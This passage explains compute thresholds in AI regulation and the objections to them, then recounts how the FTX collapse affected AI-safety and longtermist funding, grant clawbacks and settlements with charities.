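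The controls also showed that a chipmaker could avoid a rule based on measurements by altering its product. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was above two limits, one for processing performance and one of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the exchange rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange limit a year later.

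### Compute thresholds in law

Governments began adopting thresholds for training compute in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times the number used to train GPT-3. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced the requirement. Two large states have since passed their own laws.

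| Law | Threshold, in operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties for developers began in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In the EU, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California considers a developer's revenue as well as compute. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only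 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These laws resemble what GovAI's researchers had proposed, but it is difficult to say how much GovAI influenced them. When Heim left for the think tank RAND, GovAI wrote that his work on compute had shaped policy in both the US and the UK, though this was an employer praising a departing colleague. Others were also making similar proposals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called in early 2023 for governments to have insight into training runs above a certain size.

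### Objections

The most serious technical problem is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, not much more than it took to train GPT-3.

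DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, was trained with about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption, but in its developer's tests it performed about as well as the leading American models of the time. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Small specialized models can also fall below these thresholds. The software in GovAI's own example of misuse, the search for toxic molecules, ran on a company's in-house server and would have been far below any of them.

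Pilz, Heim and Brown replied to the efficiency problem in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better algorithms let more people reach an existing level of capability, but they also help the developers with the most compute, who can use the same methods on a larger scale. Those developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first. A threshold gives governments some time before the capability spreads, and they have to use it to build defenses. This is a good reply for general-purpose models, but it is weaker if a dangerous capability needs little compute from the start or if the leading developer publishes its model.

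Sara Hooker, who had helped write a 2023 paper with GovAI researchers on regulating the most advanced models, was more skeptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to justify fixed limits. Later developments have supported part of her case. Toby Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers can also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each question, which uses compute that a training threshold does not count. Heim and Leonie Koessler had by then defended thresholds more modestly, as a first filter for identifying models that regulators should examine. The EU's presumption works roughly this way and is easier to defend than a rule that treats every model above a threshold as dangerous.

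Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave the fullest account of the other dangers in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One is that customers lose privacy if cloud companies have to monitor what they do. How much the companies must see depends on the rule. A provider can estimate the most compute a customer could have used from the number of chips, their speed and the hours billed, without looking at the customer's data. It may need to look more closely to tell whether the customer was training a model. Whittlestone and colleagues expected identity checks to affect only a handful of customers, and Sastry and colleagues wanted to exempt both small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI.

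Compute governance could also concentrate power. Licenses cost money to obtain, which favors companies that already have lawyers and safety staff, and a government able to cut off computing power could do so to its critics. Licensing probably gives large companies little extra advantage at present, since few organizations can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations anyway. That advantage will grow if the thresholds stay fixed while chips get cheaper, because the rules will then cover smaller developers whose models are no longer unusual. A fixed threshold can thus become too strict for ordinary models while still missing dangerous ones that were trained efficiently. Sastry and colleagues recommended regular revision for this reason. The EU's law lets the Commission change its threshold, and California's requires a state agency to review its definitions every year.

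## The FTX collapse and its effect on grants, staff and funders

FTX collapsed in less than two weeks. In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them all. Bankman-Fried's personal fortune fell by nearly 94%, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022).

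The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that paid for the fund. They expected the fund to be unable to honor many of the grants it had committed to, but did not say how many or how much money was involved.

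### Unpaid grants and the emergency form

A grantee's position depended on how much of the grant had arrived and how much was still unspent. Grantees who had been promised money but had received none lost income they might already have planned to spend on salaries. Those who had received and spent their grants kept the benefit of the work but faced a possible clawback, a bankrupt company's legal attempt to recover money it paid out before it failed. Grantees with unspent money faced the same risk and also had to decide whether to keep using it. The $132 million in grants and investments that the fund had approved by June therefore does not measure what grantees lost.

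Open Philanthropy soon opened an emergency application form for people in all these positions who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. Applicants could ask Open Philanthropy to replace money that had never arrived or that they wanted to set aside for FTX's creditors. People who had expected a grant from one of the Future Fund's grantees could also apply. The form was short, and at least one applicant found that it asked for material already sent to the Future Fund rather than a new proposal.

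Open Philanthropy judged these applications by the same standard as its other longtermist grants, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It did not plan to insure grantees against clawbacks. Insurance could have cost less than replacing every grant, since many clawbacks might never happen. But as one commenter pointed out, an insured grantee is a more attractive target for a lawsuit, because the other side knows that someone can pay.

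Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the number or total value of its emergency grants. A reader asked about this in a comment on the announcement five months later and got no visible reply. Berger lists the program among the highlights of 2022 but gives no total.

### The pause and the new funding bar

Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but it now had many more projects to consider. Holden Karnofsky, its co-chief executive, announced in November that it would pause most new longtermist commitments. Grantmakers could still approve urgent projects that seemed very likely to meet a higher bar for expected cost-effectiveness. Most of these grants were small. The $5.16 million award to the Center for AI Safety is also dated November, so either Open Philanthropy had approved it before the pause or it was an unusually large exception.

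The pause lasted about six or seven weeks. Karnofsky announced its end on 30 January 2023, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, but said it had stopped applying about a month earlier.

Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy's team leads had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes split a grant into parts, because the first $1 million often does more for a project than the second. Karnofsky merged the lists into a single ranking, mostly deferring to the team leads. He could then see which grants any given total budget would have covered.

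To set a budget, Karnofsky then estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it meant to use up its longtermist money in 20 to 50 years. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting sum each year exhausts it in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% exhausts it in 50. He did not consider this a large difference. A bigger uncertainty was how much of Open Philanthropy's money would go to longtermist work. He assumed 30% to 50%, and at 50% it could spend two thirds more than at 30%.

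Finally, he divided the ranked grants into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each one. Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. By value, about 40% of its own longtermist grants from the previous 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have passed the new bar. These percentages exclude the FTX-linked grants, so they do not show how many of the Future Fund's projects would have qualified.

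Under this method, the bar depends on what else needs money. Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend and receives $150 million of proposals. It can fund the best two thirds. If another funder fails and leaves $50 million of equally good proposals unfunded, the same budget covers only the best half. Some projects are then rejected even though neither they nor the budget has changed. For this reason, Karnofsky said that the grants below the new bar had not necessarily been bad. He still expected Open Philanthropy's total longtermist spending to stay level or rise.

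He wrote that, in theory, a funder should estimate the good done by each dollar and compare it with the worst grant it would ever make. He had seen several attempts at this and trusted none of them enough to act on the results. He called his own method "very messy" and said it relied heavily on intuition.

Open Philanthropy defined its funding bar by comparison with particular grants that it did not name, so grantees could not easily tell whether they met it. A commenter who worked with the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship wanted the full list of grants and tiers published, arguing that founders hesitated to start longtermist projects when they could not judge their chances of funding, and that other donors could use the list to find gaps. Another commenter replied that readers would mistake a grant's tier for a judgment of the whole organization. Several grantees, including Peter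 Wildeford of Rethink Priorities, offered to have their own tiers made public. Sharing each tier privately with the grantee would have avoided most of the objections and still helped people plan. Karnofsky later said he expected to end support for more projects than usual, generally with enough notice for them to adjust.

### Effects on AI governance groups

The Future Fund had approved large awards for several groups that did some AI governance work, including the Simon Institute and Rethink Priorities. The two grants it approved for the Legal Priorities Project totaled $1.18 million, a large sum for an organization that had 3.6 full-time-equivalent researchers in 2022, according to its annual report. Some of the approved money may not have arrived by November. The awards indicate how exposed the groups were, but they do not show that any of them cut staff or delayed hiring.

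GovAI seems to have come through the collapse well. It called 2023 its most productive year yet. Donors also kept giving to it through its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, while Effective Ventures was still exposed to claims from FTX. Jaan Tallinn gave GovAI $116,000 through Effective Ventures in a 2023 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*.

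The Center for AI Safety had more direct ties to FTX. For a time, Open Philanthropy increased its support for the Center, and its grants of November 2022 and April 2023 together exceeded what the Center had received from FTX companies. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* (2023) then provided $1,866,559, or about a year of operating costs. An exit grant gives an organization time to find other donors when a funder is ending its support.

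### Clawbacks and settlements

US bankruptcy law allows a failed company's managers to recover some earlier payments, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. They can do this by showing either that the company made a payment with intent to cheat its creditors, or that it was insolvent and got too little in return. The second route is a particular problem for charities because a donor normally gets nothing of equal value back.

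The FTX estate, meaning the bankrupt companies under their new managers, had over 1,200 charitable donations to consider, and its lawyers began with the largest. The biggest known settlement was with Effective Ventures, GovAI's fiscal sponsor. In late 2023, the organization's *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* announced that its British and American charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

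Separate records of the two payments confirm that total. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the British regulator's report, states that the UK charity returned $4,246,503. That leaves $22,540,000 for the American charity, which matches the figure that commenters on a post by Habryka found in the court papers. As part of the deal, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million more that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019.

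GovAI does not seem to have paid for any of the settlement. Effective Ventures said the money came either originally from FTX or from donors who agreed to this use. A commenter who read the American charity's court papers listed the main projects for which FTX had intended its donations, and GovAI was not among them.

The collapse exposed weaknesses in how the UK charity was run. One of its trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Charity Commission found that this made it unclear at times whether they were acting for the charity or for the foundation. Until October 2022 the charity had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest. But the Commission found no evidence that either trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It concluded that the other trustees had responded quickly when FTX failed,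 setting aside the FTX money they still held. Both trustees with FTX connections resigned. Effective Ventures then decided to turn its projects into independent organizations, partly because the crisis had shown the disadvantages of keeping so many of them in one legal entity.

The estate had more difficulty with the Center for AI Safety. On 25 October 2023 it asked the court to help it get documents about $6.5 million that the Center had received between May and September 2022. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reports that, according to the estate, the Center had refused to explain voluntarily how it had handled the money and had not answered a formal request, and a phone call in August and emails in October had not resolved the matter. The estate had not yet sued for repayment. There appears to be no public report of how the matter ended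 or whether the Center returned any money.

The Center's finances leave the matter unclear. Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings, lists the Center's total 2022 revenue as $6,660,060. The FTX transfers and Open Philanthropy's November grant total about $11.7 million, so the Center cannot have recorded both in full as revenue that year. It may have counted the grant in 2023, or treated some of the FTX money as money it might have to repay.

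Most of the recoveries did not require a lawsuit. According to the 2024 report of the bankruptcy court's independent examiner, the estate had by then collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without litigation. Effective Ventures' payments would account for nearly two fifths of that. The estate's lawyers had decided that the smallest donations were not worth pursuing, but they had not published a cutoff. Molly, who cited the report on behalf of Open Philanthropy's legal team, knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money back.

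Some recipients negotiated with the FTX estate. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, had directed a $1.5 million grant that FTX funded through another nonprofit. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the other nonprofit each repay half, less legal and administrative costs, and GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024. In return, the charities that had received the money no longer faced a possible claim.

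By June 2024 the estate had sued the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The general deadline for filing was November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy. It did not protect organizations that the estate had already sued or that had signed an agreement extending the time limit. A letter demanding repayment did not preserve a claim past the deadline. Recipients outside the United States might still face claims under their own countries' laws, though the estate is unlikely to find small grants worth pursuing.

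On 8 November 2024, just before the deadline for such suits, the FTX estate sued Goodly Labs, a nonprofit focused on AI, over two payments totaling $685,000. The second, for $185,000, arrived less than four weeks before FTX failed. Goodly argued that the money came from FTX's foundation, which was not bankrupt. In February 2026 a judge of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware let the main claims go ahead (*Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*). According to the complaint, the money went from the bankrupt companies through the foundation to Goodly on the same day. The judge also accepted that the donations could have furthered the fraud by improving Bankman-Fried's reputation, which helped attract investors.

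The judge dismissed a separate unjust enrichment claim against Goodly because the estate had not alleged that Goodly knew about the fraud or did anything wrong. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the estate still had to prove them. But the ruling shows why good faith was not a complete defense for a charity.

### The debate over returning money voluntarily

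The main moral argument for returning the money was that much of it had belonged to FTX's customers. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does technical research on AI safety, set its grant aside soon after the collapse and later returned it, less legal and administrative costs. ARC's *Funding from FTX* called the decision fairly easy, because ARC had not spent most of the money and other donors were happy to fill the gap. ARC thought the decision was harder for groups that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started.

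A group in that position could repay only by taking money from its current work or from donors unconnected to FTX. Grantees also had practical reasons to wait. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the law would allow them to return money directly, and a grantee that paid the wrong party might have faced a second demand from the estate.

The argument for repayment weakened as the estate recovered more money. By August 2024 its plan promised creditors more than 100% of their claims, according to Blockworks' *FTX, Alameda to pay $12.7B in CFTC settlement per court*. But the plan valued those claims at November 2022 prices. Bitcoin's price had more than tripled since then, so customers who had held bitcoin on the exchange would get back much less than their coins were worth in August 2024.

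Some people had taken FTX's money despite doubts about its founder. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote in a comment on the resignation statement by Beckstead and colleagues that he had warned many people about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty. He had still accepted a Future Fund grant, partly because this left other funders more money for better things. That argument is reasonable when a donor of bad character is giving away his own money, but it gives a grantee no reason to keep money the donor had taken from someone else.

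### Other causes of the change in funding

The FTX collapse was only one reason money became harder to get. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. Shares in Meta, one source of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth, had fallen steeply. Open Philanthropy had already changed its plans in mid-2022, when FTX still seemed healthy, and gave GiveWell's recommended charities $350 million instead of the tentatively planned $500 million. Karnofsky also attributed the higher bar for longtermist grants partly to the growth of the field, which brought in more good applications, but he did not estimate how much each cause had contributed.

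Almost a year later, in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023), Skoglund and Jona judged that the collapse had removed potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year from expected longtermist funding. People had hoped for most of that money, but the Future Fund had never promised it to a particular group. The fund's identifiable AI governance grants had been small, so its grantees in that area probably lost less from canceled awards than from the disappearance of a second large funder and the tougher competition for Open Philanthropy's money.

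Other donors made up some of the difference. Skoglund and Jona counted five new grantmaking bodies in 2023. They expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to give $30 million to $42 million that year, up from about $18 million in 2022, and thought Tallinn's priorities now favored AI governance. Stephen McAleese had projected a fall of about 30% in AI safety funding from the major effective altruist donors. Skoglund and Jona agreed that funding would probably fall but thought he had underestimated Open Philanthropy's spending. They described their observations as "hot takes" based mostly on anecdotes and forum posts.

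In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund expected to be short by about $450,000 a month, partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it directly. Open Philanthropy had instead begun to match other people's donations to the fund, up to $3.5 million, so that the two organizations could become more independent of each other. Open Philanthropy's own AI teams had too few staff to evaluate all the plausible applications, so some projects went without money that Open Philanthropy might have been willing to give them.

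ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and it soon drew politicians and new donors to AI policy. Longview Philanthropy very roughly estimated that new donations to AI safety would reach $20 million to $100 million in 2024. Demand for GovAI's work was rising at the same time, so its productive 2023 is poor evidence that the collapse did little harm. Records of what the Future Fund had promised and paid to each group would make it easier to separate the effect of the collapse from that of rising demand. The list that the estate's lawyers gave the examiner covers donations FTX made but omits grants it promised and never paid.
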